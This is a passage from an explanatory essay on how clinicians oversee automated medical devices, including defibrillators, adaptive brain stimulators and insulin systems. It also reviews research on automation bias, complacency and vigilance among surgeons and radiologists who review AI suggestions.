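A clinic could easily overlook this while carrying out every scheduled check. Suppose a nurse reads a patient's record every three months and finds a healthy battery, sound wires and no shocks. The device is working as programmed, so nothing in the record prompts anyone to review the most important decision, which is whether it should treat a heart rate of 170 after 2.5 seconds. The patient could have regular reviews for ten years without anyone reconsidering that decision.

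Research records can have the same gap. *Temporal trends in the primary prevention of implantable cardioverter-defibrillator selection*, a study of long-term outcomes, lacked enough information about programming to test its effect. To audit its own oversight, a hospital would need to record each patient's limits, who chose them and when someone last reconsidered them.

Practice has improved. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* reports that 7% of patients with modern programming get an inappropriate shock over four years.

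### A brain signal with a floor and a ceiling

In deep brain stimulation, a generator under the skin sends electrical pulses through wires into the brain. The pulses ease the stiffness, slowness and tremor of Parkinson's disease. Most patients also take levodopa, a drug whose effect rises and falls during the day. Ordinary stimulation is constant, so it may be too weak when the drug wears off and too strong when the drug peaks, which can cause involuntary movements (*dyskinesia*).

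Adaptive stimulation varies the strength of the pulses in response to electrical activity around the wires. The device responds to a rhythm between 8 and 30 cycles a second, mostly in the beta band. The rhythm tends to be strong when symptoms are bad and weak when the drug is working.

*Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) describes two modes of adaptive deep brain stimulation in Medtronic's Percept implant. In dual-threshold mode, stimulation rises when the signal goes above an upper threshold, falls when it drops below a lower one, and otherwise stays the same. By default, stimulation takes 2.5 minutes to rise and 5 minutes to fall. In single-threshold mode, there is only one threshold, and stimulation moves between its minimum and maximum in a quarter of a second. At its fastest, it could change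 direction about once a second.

A clinician chooses the thresholds and also sets a floor and a ceiling for the stimulation itself. For dual-threshold mode, the main steps in the trial were:

1. With the patient off medication, find the highest safe strength that controls symptoms with minimal side effects. This becomes the ceiling.
2. With the patient on medication, find the lowest strength that still controls symptoms. This becomes the floor.
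3. With the patient off medication, set stimulation to the floor and average the brain signal over 30 seconds. This gives the upper threshold.
4. Set stimulation to the ceiling and average the signal for another 30 seconds. This gives the lower threshold.
5. Test how quickly stimulation should change, then check the patient again after the medication takes effect.

Stimulation has a lower limit because in previous studies it could fall to zero, and in at least one of them symptoms sometimes returned. An upper limit alone would not have protected patients from too little stimulation.

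The thresholds that govern stimulation day and night thus start from two half-minute recordings. Clinicians in the trial had up to two months to refine them, using the patient's reports and a chart of the signal recorded at home. The implant can store that chart for up to 60 days, but only as ten-minute averages. In single-threshold mode, one point on the chart may cover hundreds of adjustments. A clinician can tell from the chart whether the stimulation follows a sensible daily pattern, but not whether any one adjustment was right.

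### What counted as success in ADAPT-PD

The ADAPT-PD trial enrolled patients already stable on continuous stimulation. Those who tolerated both adaptive modes spent 30 days at home in each, in random order. They knew the mode was adaptive, but not which of the two it was.

In *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease*, Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues (2025) report results for the main group of 68 enrolled patients. Of those who tried the dual-threshold mode, 91% met the performance goal, as did 79% of those who tried the single-threshold mode.

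These percentages are based on diaries in which patients recorded their "on" time, when their symptoms were under control. Success meant losing less than two hours a day of on-time free of troublesome dyskinesia, so a patient who lost an hour and a half would count as a success. The researchers adopted this two-hour rule after the fact because the original rule could have exaggerated the success rate. The new rule was stricter, but FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) notes that the change prevented a formal test of the result.

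The analysis also left out patients who found a mode unacceptable while clinicians were adjusting it: 6 of 46 for dual-threshold and 8 of 43 for single-threshold. Counting them as failures lowers the success rates to about 79% and 64%.

On average, patients did at least as well as before. Medtronic reports 1.3 more hours a day of good on-time with dual-threshold stimulation and 0.6 more with single-threshold stimulation. Patients knew which treatment they were getting, so their expectations could account for some of that gain. All but one of the side effects caused by stimulation resolved during the adjustment phase, so the months of repeated human correction seem to have been important to safety.

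The conference abstract *Chronic Adaptive DBS Provides Similar "On" Time with Trend of Improvement* also reports in its title that 98% of participants chose to stay on adaptive stimulation. Patients made that choice only after accepting at least one mode. In the FDA account, which includes a second group of 17 patients, 60 of 85 reached that point. Many of the others dropped out because they had no usable brain signal. Over the whole study, six patients left because they did better on continuous stimulation.

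The energy savings were also smaller than in earlier studies. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* cites a pooled analysis of 19 small studies in which adaptive stimulation used about 55% less energy. ADAPT-PD found a 15% reduction with the single-threshold mode. The floor probably explains part of the difference, since stimulation that can't drop to zero saves less energy.

### A feature already inside the implant

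The FDA approved adaptive stimulation on 20 February 2025. Medtronic's Percept implants, which the agency first approved in 2020, already contained the software, but the company had kept it disabled. A clinician can therefore switch a patient from fixed to self-adjusting stimulation without surgery. A patient who agreed to the operation in 2020 may have had no reason to discuss what it would mean for the implant to adjust itself.

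The approval came with a warning about an error that the floor and ceiling can't prevent. Some patients have two generators, one for each side of the brain. One generator could pick up the other's pulses and adjust stimulation in response to those instead of the brain's activity, while staying within the clinician's limits. ADAPT-PD excluded such patients, and the labelling tells clinicians not to use the adaptive feature in anyone with more than one generator.

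Movement and heartbeats can also contaminate the signal. The implant averages the signal and waits before responding, which filters out some of the contamination, but not always enough. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease*, clinicians programmed the commercial version for eight patients. They had trouble choosing the signal and the thresholds, and contamination made some implants adapt wrongly. Six patients chose to keep adaptive stimulation, and three improved significantly in both overall well-being and movement.

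In *At home monitoring of chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (January 2026), Cui, Choi and colleagues wrote that research on long-term use at home was still limited. For now, clinicians are setting limits for years of use based on about a year of trial evidence.

### Responding to seizures

Responsive stimulation for epilepsy also reads a brain signal, but it works more like a defibrillator. The main example is NeuroPace's RNS System, which the FDA approved in 2013 for adults whose seizures start in one or two places in the brain and resist drugs. A generator set into the skull records from wires near those places and sends a brief burst of pulses when it detects a pattern that may lead to a seizure. It can detect hundreds or more of these patterns each day, but the stimulation usually totals only a few minutes.

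The clinician picks the patterns from the patient's recordings and sets the strength of the response. Both choices are harder to check than in Parkinson's disease. If a neurologist sets adaptive stimulation too low, the patient's hand may stiffen in the clinic within minutes. If a patient has three seizures a month, it may take several months to tell whether a new setting works, and most patients can't feel the bursts.

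In the blinded part of the main trial, which had 191 patients, seizures fell by 38% with stimulation and 17% with the generator implanted but not stimulating. After nine years, the median reduction was 75% among patients still in follow-up. Repeated reprogramming, changes in medication, gradual effects of stimulation on the brain, and the departure of patients who weren't benefiting may all have contributed to the improvement. These explanations can't be separated because there was no control group by then.

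### Insulin, one task at a time

Automated insulin delivery is the clearest example of tasks passing from a person to an algorithm. The pump is usually worn on the body rather than implanted, and it delivers insulin through a thin tube or needle under the skin. A separate sensor measures glucose just beneath the skin. People with type 1 diabetes, who make almost no insulin, need a steady background (*basal*) dose, extra *correction* doses when glucose is high, and a dose for each meal.

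| System | Basal dose | Correction dose | Meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pump | Clinician and patient program it | Patient requests it | Patient counts the carbohydrate |
| Early hybrid systems | Algorithm | Patient requests it | Patient counts the carbohydrate |
| Later hybrid systems | Algorithm | Algorithm gives at least some | Patient counts the carbohydrate |
| Bionic pancreas | Algorithm | Algorithm | Patient announces a meal and its rough size |
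| Fully automated systems | Algorithm | Algorithm | Patient enters nothing |

The bionic pancreas, sold as the iLet, removed most of the clinician's limits as well as the patient's dose calculations. According to *Review wetenschappelijk congres American Diabetes Association*, the system starts from body weight alone and makes every dosing decision. Users and clinicians can shift the glucose target a little, but they can't program a basal rate or set how much insulin to give for a given amount of carbohydrate. The manufacturer's algorithm works out both during use. Much of the oversight that a cardiologist exercises through an implant's settings therefore falls here to the people who designed and tested the algorithm.

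The main trial, published in 2022, assigned 219 people with type 1 diabetes to the bionic pancreas and 107 to their usual care for 13 weeks. Many in the usual-care group already used some automation. HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over about three months, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the bionic pancreas and stayed at 7.7% with usual care. The two groups spent about the same share of time with very low glucose. Severe hypoglycaemia, in which glucose falls so low that the person needs help, occurred 17.7 times per 100 person-years with the bionic pancreas and 10.8 times with usual care. The trial was too small to show whether that difference was due to chance.

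A later meta-analysis, *Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas*, also found that HbA1c fell by about half a percentage point, with minimal increases in hypoglycaemia. The smallest of its four studies had 90 participants, the same number as a follow-up study of people from the 2022 trial's usual-care group. If these are the same study, the meta-analysis adds less independent evidence than four separate studies would.

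Dropping meal entry is harder, because the algorithm can't respond until glucose is already rising, and insulin injected under the skin takes about an hour to reach its full effect. Two small trials tested this in adults with type 2 diabetes, whose bodies usually still make some insulin. In *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes*, patients spent 66% of the time in the target glucose range on the automated system, compared with 32% on their usual therapy. Nobody had severe hypoglycaemia on either treatment. *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy in adults* studied patients on dialysis, whose insulin needs are particularly unpredictable. They spent 53% of the time in a slightly narrower target range on the automated system, compared with 38% on usual therapy.

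One patient in the dialysis trial had severe hypoglycaemia during the automated period, but the system had been off for at least 24 hours. Other failures were mechanical. In the type 2 trial, all six device faults occurred in the automated period. Four were in pumps, and none harmed anyone. In the follow-up study of the bionic pancreas, a child's tubing assembly failed, causing ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood that results from a lack of insulin. An algorithm can increase the insulin dose when glucose rises, but that doesn't help if the insulin isn't reaching the body. Someone has to suspect the tubing, replace it and perhaps inject insulin.

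Some patients keep far more control. They set up the open-source software Loop themselves and choose their own doses and limits. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* followed Loop users for six months and recorded 18.7 severe hypoglycaemia events per 100 person-years, compared with the rate of 181 that users had reported for the three months before the study. This comparison probably overstates the drop, since the earlier figure relied on memory and some people may have started using Loop after a bad spell. But only one of the 51 events during the study was attributable to Loop, so these patients don't seem to have set reckless limits.

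### Remote monitoring and the people who read it

A defibrillator can send its records to the clinic through a phone or a bedside transmitter, so the clinic can learn of a shock, a failing wire or a new bout of atrial fibrillation before the next appointment. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* recommends remote monitoring whenever feasible.

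In CONNECT, an American trial of nearly 2,000 patients published in 2011, remote monitoring cut the median time from a heart event to a clinical decision from 22 days with office visits to 4.6 days. The delay matters because a worn wire that causes one inappropriate shock may cause ten more the following week.

Staff have to review the data that implants transmit. In 2023, an international group of heart-rhythm societies recommended at least three full-time staff for every 1,000 remotely monitored patients. If each works 1,700 hours a year, that comes to about five hours of staff time per patient per year. That time has to cover alerts, routine reports, phone calls, paperwork and patients whose transmitters have stopped working.

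Whether five staff hours per patient per year are enough depends on how many alerts the devices are set to send. Suppose each patient generates one alert a month and each alert takes ten minutes. A clinic with 1,000 patients would spend 2,000 hours a year on alerts, or about 40% of the staff's time. At three alerts a month, it would need 6,000 hours, which is more than the staff's total working time. The clinic could hire more people, let alerts wait, or set the devices to report less.

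It is often sensible to reduce alerts, such as daily messages about atrial fibrillation that the clinic already knows about. But switching off an alert limits the staff's own supervision, so it needs as much care as setting a limit on the device. Staff under pressure can easily switch off the wrong alert, because having fewer alerts brings immediate relief, while the event that would have triggered an important one may not happen for years.

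Remote monitoring is not usually an emergency service. If a clinic reads alerts only during office hours, an alert sent on Friday evening may wait until Monday, and a patient who believes someone is watching the heart trace all weekend may put off calling an ambulance. Clinicians also generally can't reprogram a defibrillator through its monitoring system, so one who spots a bad setting still has to bring the patient in to change it.

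### Is the patient a supervisor?

Patients are the only people always present when these devices act. They can notice some errors well before a clinic could, but what they can do about them varies widely.

| Device | What the patient can notice | What the patient can do at once |
|---|---|---|
| Defibrillator | A shock, and sometimes a fast heartbeat | Call for help |
| Adaptive brain stimulator | Symptoms and side effects | Pause the adaptive mode |
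| Responsive brain stimulator | Some seizures, but rarely the stimulation | Mark an event for the clinic, or hold a magnet over the generator to suspend stimulation |
| Insulin system | Glucose readings, alarms and symptoms | Eat sugar, stop the pump or inject insulin |

The insulin user is clearly a supervisor on the loop, because they can see the glucose level the system is meant to control, usually have time to act, and can do something effective.

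The Parkinson's patient has less control but can pause the adaptive mode. Pausing returns stimulation to a fixed level that the clinician chose, so a patient who can't tell what has gone wrong can still reach a safe state. Stanslaski and colleagues report that patients in the trial were to pause whenever they felt the adaptive mode wasn't working well, and to tell the clinician. The FDA document also rules out deep brain stimulation for patients who can't operate the patient controller and have nobody to help them, so the agency in effect treats having someone who can operate it as part of the implant's safety.

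When the device acts on the brain, though, patients can't reliably judge a setting by how it makes them feel. The FDA lists confusion, apathy and euphoria as possible side effects. A patient made euphoric by too much stimulation may report that the new setting is wonderful, so a spouse may be a better judge.

A patient with a defibrillator can report a shock but cannot prevent the next one by stopping the device or returning it to a safer setting. The patient can only inform the supervisor, which helps only if the clinic answers the phone and has someone who can change the settings. A hospital that counted such patients as a safeguard would be giving them a duty they cannot carry out.

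*Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* suggests having patients confirm defibrillator therapy through a mobile app, though this is still a concept. Heart rate alone is a poor predictor of collapse, and a patient who is awake and feels well may be able to wait for the rhythm to stop by itself. An unconscious patient can't answer, so the device would have to treat a lack of response as permission. A clinician would also have to set a time limit in advance, after which the device would treat a continuing rhythm even if the patient had said no, because a person can feel well at the start of a rhythm that will kill them.

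## Why people miss the errors of a machine they trust

Unlike a patient with a badly set defibrillator, surgeons and capsule readers can usually act on a machine's mistakes, because they can see the images and can reject or stop what the machine is doing. In experiments, they still let many errors through.

Explanations of why people miss the errors of a machine they trust often fail to distinguish between automation bias, automation complacency and the decline of vigilance. A hospital that confuses them may choose the wrong remedy, such as rest breaks for a surgeon who believes the machine is more reliable than they are.

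### Bias, complacency and vigilance

Imagine three surgeons who supervise the same kind of bone-milling robot.

A surgeon looks at the software's plan and thinks the implant is slightly too large for the bone, but accepts the plan because the software is usually right. This is automation bias, because the surgeon had evidence against the plan and followed it anyway.

Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a machine less closely after it has worked reliably. For example, a surgeon who has watched a robot mill two hundred bones without a fault may look away when the anaesthetist asks her a question, and miss the cutter starting to go wrong. In her first week with the robot, she would have kept her eyes on it.

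The third doesn't trust the robot at all and watches it constantly. After forty uneventful minutes, his attention slips and he misses a small change in the picture, because vigilance declines over time whether or not he trusts the robot.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on both problems and proposed a common explanation based on attention. It found that complacency appears when people do several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. The second surgeon looked away because someone needed an answer and the robot didn't seem to need watching. Both experts and beginners become complacent, and simple practice doesn't prevent it.

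Automation bias leads to *commission errors*, in which a person follows wrong advice, and *omission errors*, in which a person does nothing because the machine gave no warning. The person relies on the machine's answer instead of searching for information themselves. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, training and instructions don't prevent the bias, and it affects teams as well as individuals. This is discouraging because Article 14 of the EU's AI Act relies on supervisors being able to stay aware of the bias.

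Vigilance has been studied for longer, often in people who watch for rare signals. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that people get worse at detecting infrequent, unpredictable events the longer they watch, and that several studies suggest nobody can do it efficiently for hours. When the machine is very reliable, people also become complacent. According to its subtitle, a related experiment, *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, found that people's minds wandered independently of how reliable the automation was. If that holds in surgery, the third surgeon's distrust protects him less than he thinks.

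Automation bias and complacency are not always easy to tell apart. A doctor who overlooks a lesion the software didn't mark may have taken the missing box as evidence that the bowel was healthy, which is bias, or may just have looked less carefully, which is complacency. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues classify the machine's errors instead of the person's thoughts. They treat wrong advice as the trigger for bias and missing advice as the test of complacency, and they look at the first failure after a long run of correct operation. This method is practical for experiments and suits capsule software, which can make either kind of error.

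Complacency is also hard to define fairly. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* sets out the usual definition, that people are complacent when they check a machine less often than they should and performance suffers as a result. But the rules for surgical robots don't specify how often people should check. If a robot goes wrong once in 10,000 operations, a surgeon who turns away for two seconds to answer the anaesthetist may be using her attention sensibly, and people will call it complacency only if the robot goes wrong during that operation.

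Some surgical writing uses the term "automation complacency" more broadly. *The digital scalpel* describes it as a progressive loss of manual skill and awareness. Loss of skill is a separate problem, because a surgeon can keep their manual skill and still fail to check what the machine is doing.

### Nineteen surgeons and 71 wrong suggestions

In 2026, Morais, Filicori and colleagues reported in *Surgical Endoscopy* on how surgeons respond to wrong advice about where to cut. According to STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a newsletter summary for surgeons, nineteen surgeons looked at 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder removals, with overlays that supposedly came from an AI system. The overlays were mock-ups, and some were wrong.

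The surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong suggestions, or 60.6%, and 76.9% of the correct ones. Overall, they made the right choice 65.4% of the time.

These percentages imply about 160 correct suggestions, for a total of 231 judgements. A surgeon who accepted every overlay would have been right on 160 of them, or 69%. By this measure, the surgeons' review made the result slightly worse.

STITCHES presents this as automation bias, and some of it probably is. But the surgeons also rejected nearly a quarter of the correct suggestions, which doesn't look like blind trust. They accepted wrong overlays only 16 percentage points less often than correct ones, so they seem to have had trouble telling the two apart. Isolating the bias would require knowing which frames each surgeon would have judged correctly without an overlay, which the acceptance rates alone can't show.

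The setting could have led the surgeons to miss more errors than they would in a real operation, or fewer. With only a still frame, a surgeon who was unsure could not move the camera, lift the tissue or look from another angle. No patient was at risk, so a wrong answer had no consequences. But the surgeons also had no bleeding to control and no team to direct, and Parasuraman and Manzey's review suggests that such competing tasks make checking worse. The researchers also invented the errors, and a real system's mistakes may be easier to spot, or much harder.

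In *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper for an American society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) consider plausible but wrong advice particularly dangerous. They point out that designers of surgical AI assume the surgeon will provide critical oversight, but that biases toward trusting the system can disable that oversight.

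### What radiologists did with wrong advice

In the best-known earlier experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing findings in the breast. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each mammogram. Its suggestions were all correct for the first ten, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

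| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, which also lists the most experienced group's average experience as more than 15 years. The three groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was right, so an audit of only those cases would have shown no reason to prefer experienced radiologists.

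Experience helped when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced radiologists read only 45.5% of those mammograms correctly. That figure is rough because that group had only five people. The table compares right advice with wrong advice, but it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done with no advice.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy below the unaided level.

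*Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports a much smaller effect. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, once alone and once with AI. The software improved their performance overall, but wrong advice overturned previously correct judgements at a rate of 7%. This rate measures something different from the 60.6% among the surgeons. It counts only cases in which an expert abandoned a correct answer, which makes it a stricter test of automation bias. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them worse. Experts who felt more confident while using the AI also relied on it more, so a supervisor's confidence is poor evidence that they have checked the machine's output.

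Experience protected readers fully in one small study. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers look for aneurysms, weak bulging spots in the brain's arteries. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 7 of 30 readings unremarkable, down from 19 of 30 without the mark. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable either way. An expert can inspect the vessel that a false mark points to, but a suggested BI-RADS grade for a breast scan is harder to check because it is itself a judgement. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) offers a similar explanation for why AI helps with some tasks more than others, but calls it an untested hypothesis.

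Errors may be harder to catch when the AI fails to mark something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 39%, compared with 71% for the same cancers without AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on a radiology news site, adds that readers fixated on these cancers less often and for less time. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. Still, this is the closest evidence to the problem of capsule images that software leaves unmarked, because readers looked less at visible cancers when the AI had not marked them.

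Even a correct overlay could also interfere with a surgeon. *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery* randomly assigned surgeons to watch videos with or without AI enhancement. In one video, surgeons with a formal qualification in endoscopic surgery recognised the injury 70.4% of the time with the enhancement and 84.6% without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, and surgeons without the qualification did better with the enhancement.

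Sánchez's review also describes an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI. A surgeon who defers to software might therefore have deferred to a senior colleague too. In another experiment, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six cases, and those who received deliberately wrong suggestions in three of them reasoned less accurately than the others. The course didn't fully protect them. It may still have helped somewhat, but the trial couldn't test this because everyone in it had taken the course.

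### One thousand suggestions

About 30% of the suggestions in the surgical and mammography experiments were wrong, and no hospital would keep a system like that for long. Suppose instead that 5% of a system's 1,000 suggestions are wrong, and that surgeons respond at the rates Morais and colleagues found.

| | Surgeon accepts | Surgeon rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestions | 731 | 219 | 950 |
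| Wrong suggestions | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 761 | 239 | 1,000 |

The surgeons accept about 30 of the wrong suggestions and reject about 20. Of the suggestions they accept, 4% are wrong, compared with 5% of all suggestions before review. They also reject 11 correct suggestions for every error they catch. This may not matter if the surgeon then cuts somewhere equally safe, but if the surgeon's own choice is sometimes worse, the review could do more harm than good.

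The example uses rates from an experiment with many errors for a system with few, where people would behave differently. A surgeon who rejected 239 suggestions would find out, at least sometimes, that the software had been right. After enough of these cases, she would object less often. Experiments on automation suggest the same. People detect more failures when the machine is less reliable, according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, but still fewer than when they do the task by hand.

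Suppose the surgeons adapt until they accept 97% of correct suggestions and 80% of wrong ones. These rates are invented, but the direction of the change is realistic. The surgeons now miss 40 errors and catch only 10, but they reject only about 29 correct suggestions, down from 219. They make the right choice in about 932 of 1,000 cases, up from 751. An audit of overall accuracy would therefore show a large improvement, even though the surgeons had become half as likely to catch an error.

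The stakes in a real operation might have the opposite effect, because a surgeon cutting near a bile duct has strong reasons to check carefully. So the 30 errors are just arithmetic and shouldn't be read as a forecast for any real system.

Trust may also be slow to adjust when the machine changes. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests that people under heavy workload may stop tracking how well a machine performs and rely on their earlier impression. This is a conjecture, because the study had people do only one task at a time, but it is worrying for software that manufacturers can update after clearance. An operating team might trust a new version because the old one worked well.

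### Nobody seems to have timed a surgeon taking over

Surgeons have time to think when they accept or reject a suggestion, but they may not when they take over from a moving robot. No published experiment seems to have measured how quickly surgeons notice and stop an unannounced error in an automated surgical task. The trials of autonomous surgery don't show this, because STAR, the bowel-stitching robot, waited for its operator's approval before each firing of the needle, and SRT-H, the gallbladder robot, corrected its own mistakes.

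The closest evidence comes from research on cars. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* notes that drivers have been slow to react when a partly automated car asks them to resume control, and that they can lose track of the situation around them. A surgical robot with the wrong position for the bone would not raise an alarm, so the surgeon must notice the error without the prompt those drivers received. But surgeons are also highly trained and expect to intervene, so reaction times from a driving simulator could be too short or too long for an operating theatre.

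The missing experiment wouldn't be very hard to run. Surgeons could supervise a robot as it milled thirty plastic bones correctly. Researchers could then shift the recorded position of the thirty-first by a few millimetres and measure the time between the first visible sign of trouble and the press of the stop control. The surgeons should have other work to do while they supervise, such as answering questions, since that is when complacency appears. The result would replace guesses about how long surgeons take to notice an error, which determines how far the tool travels before it stops.

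### Showing how sure the machine is

One way to make people check more carefully is to show them which of the machine's outputs are uncertain. According to RSNA, Dratsch suggested displaying the probability of each output. A reader could then concentrate on the doubtful cases.

The evidence on whether explanations and displays of uncertainty help people is mixed. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, of which 53 dealt with these features. In 38 of the 53, features such as heat maps, worked examples or confidence scores made the output easier to interpret and improved accuracy. In 22, some formats added mental load or encouraged people to rely on the machine too much. These groups overlap, so at least seven studies found both benefits and harms. The review also counts confidence scores together with other kinds of explanation,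 so its totals don't show how well confidence scores work alone.

In at least one test, written explanations didn't protect people from a machine's errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians gave a diagnosis, then saw a language model's answer, then its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, the physicians' own answers often failed to improve or got worse, and reading the reasoning didn't reduce this effect. The study's estimates are extremely imprecise, so only their direction is informative.

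According to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, a probability given to two decimal places can look more certain than the data justify. A hospital could round the number or use a three-colour scale instead.

A confidence score helps only if it tends to be lower when the machine is wrong. If a bone mill has the wrong position for the bone, it detects no error, so its display would be reassuring even as it cut in the wrong place. A score on each marked capsule image does not help the reader judge the images that the software left out. Showing the reader a few dozen images that just missed the threshold might be more useful.

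### Having the human judge first

If the machine's answer replaces the person's own search, the obvious remedy is to have the person search before seeing the answer. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports on ten radiology residents who made 2,230 mammogram readings this way. After seeing the AI's output, they changed their grade in 9.7% of readings. Their sensitivity for suspicious findings rose from 72.0% to 82.3%, and their agreement on negative findings did not fall.

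That is encouraging, because the residents used the advice without always following it. But nobody in the study saw the AI's output first, so the results can't show that the order was the reason. The reference standard was also a consensus of experts, who may have been wrong about some cancers.

A machine can still mislead people who judge first. Aubreville's experts sometimes abandoned their own correct estimate, and the physicians diagnosing rare blood diseases had also committed to an answer before the model gave them a bad one. But judging first does leave a record of both judgements, which a hospital could use to see how often the machine changed a clinician's mind and whether the change was an improvement.

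The main objection to having readers judge first is the time it takes. A capsule reader would need the full half-hour of unassisted reading and then some more, which removes the reason for buying the software. Judging first might still be practical for a sample of videos.

A surgeon using a surgical robot could mark where the implant should go before the software shows its plan. That takes a minute or two and would catch a surgeon who had stopped thinking about the plan. It can't work for the cutting, because nobody can form an independent opinion of every movement while the robot is making it.

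### Planting errors

Airport security staff see fake weapons that software inserts into X-ray images of real bags. A clinic could similarly test people who read capsule videos. It could remove the box marking a lesion that experts had already confirmed, check whether the reader found the lesion, and restore the box before the reader signed the report.

The case for planting errors in a machine's output rests on the finding that people are better at catching failures when failures are more common. Planted errors raise the apparent error rate without making the machine any worse. They also let auditors measure the share of errors a supervisor catches, which they otherwise can't do, though a precise estimate takes a long time to collect. A reader who catches 12 of 20 planted errors in a year has a measured rate of 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

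The experiments are the best evidence against expecting too much from planted errors. Morais and colleagues made nearly a third of their overlays wrong, and surgeons still accepted most of the wrong ones. Dratsch and colleagues used a similar proportion of errors and got no better result. Evidently a high error rate isn't enough to make people catch the errors. People probably also need to hear promptly which errors they missed, and the planted errors have to resemble the machine's real mistakes. For example, practice on false marks might do little for a reader whose software tends to leave lesions unmarked.

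Planting errors has two drawbacks. Readers who expect tricks may start to reject correct output, and in the 1,000-suggestion example they already reject far too much of it. Nobody can plant an error in a live operation, either, if it would reach the patient. A surgical team could instead use a simulator, or plant the error in the plan and have a lock prevent the robot from starting until someone has removed it. The practice sessions with failures that the FDA suggests for closed-loop devices are a start, but simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, so one session during initial training is unlikely to have a lasting effect.

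### Shorter watches

If attention declines with time, as the vigilance research suggests, a hospital can limit how long anyone watches. This requires no change to the machine and would best suit remote supervision, where someone at a console might otherwise watch one robot after another for an entire shift.

It does much less for the other two problems. A surgeon who believes the robot is always right will still believe that after a coffee break. The driving study's title also refers to reduced attention during short periods of automation, so even the first minutes of a watch may not be safe.

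Changing supervisors during an operation is also risky, because the replacement hasn't seen how the anatomy looked at the start or what has already gone slightly wrong. A hospital would have to weigh this risk against the departing supervisor's tiredness, and vigilance research doesn't establish how many minutes someone should supervise surgery before being replaced.

STAR's approval steps avoid some of this by dividing the monitoring into short decisions. But approval could become a reflex. An operator who has approved twenty good stitches in a row might press the key for the twenty-first before looking at it.

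## Whether supervisors keep the skill to step in

A supervisor who notices an error in time must also be able to correct it. If a surgeon stops a robotic bone mill halfway through cutting a cavity in a thigh bone, someone has to finish the cavity by hand. A surgeon who has relied on the robot for five years may not have cut one by hand in that time, and a younger colleague may never have done it.

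### Bainbridge's argument

The classic version of this worry comes from industrial plants. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, considered operators who watch an automatic process and take over when it goes wrong. Her argument rests on four premises, the last of which she mostly takes for granted:

1. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, mainly watching for faults and taking over when one occurs.
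2. Skills fade when people don't use them.
3. A takeover usually happens because something is wrong, so it demands more skill than normal running does.
4. The operator gets too little practice elsewhere to make up for what the machine has taken over.

Her conclusion is that automation leaves people with a job that only someone still controlling the process by hand could do well.

The first premise fits some surgical robots better than others. The bone mill does the routine cutting and leaves the surgeon to deal with any trouble. But STAR, the bowel-stitching robot, took over a difficult part of the operation, and researchers who want robots to steer catheters to blood clots plan to automate the hardest steps first. This hardly weakens the argument, because if such a robot fails, the surgeon has to take over at the hardest step.

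Bainbridge's second premise, that experts turn back into beginners when they don't use their skills, is famous, but she cites no study that supports it. The studies she does cite found that experienced operators brought a process smoothly to a new level, while beginners overshot and had to correct themselves. These studies show that the skill is valuable, but not that experts lose it. Few people would doubt that unused skills fade eventually, but it matters a great deal to a hospital whether that takes six months or fifteen years.

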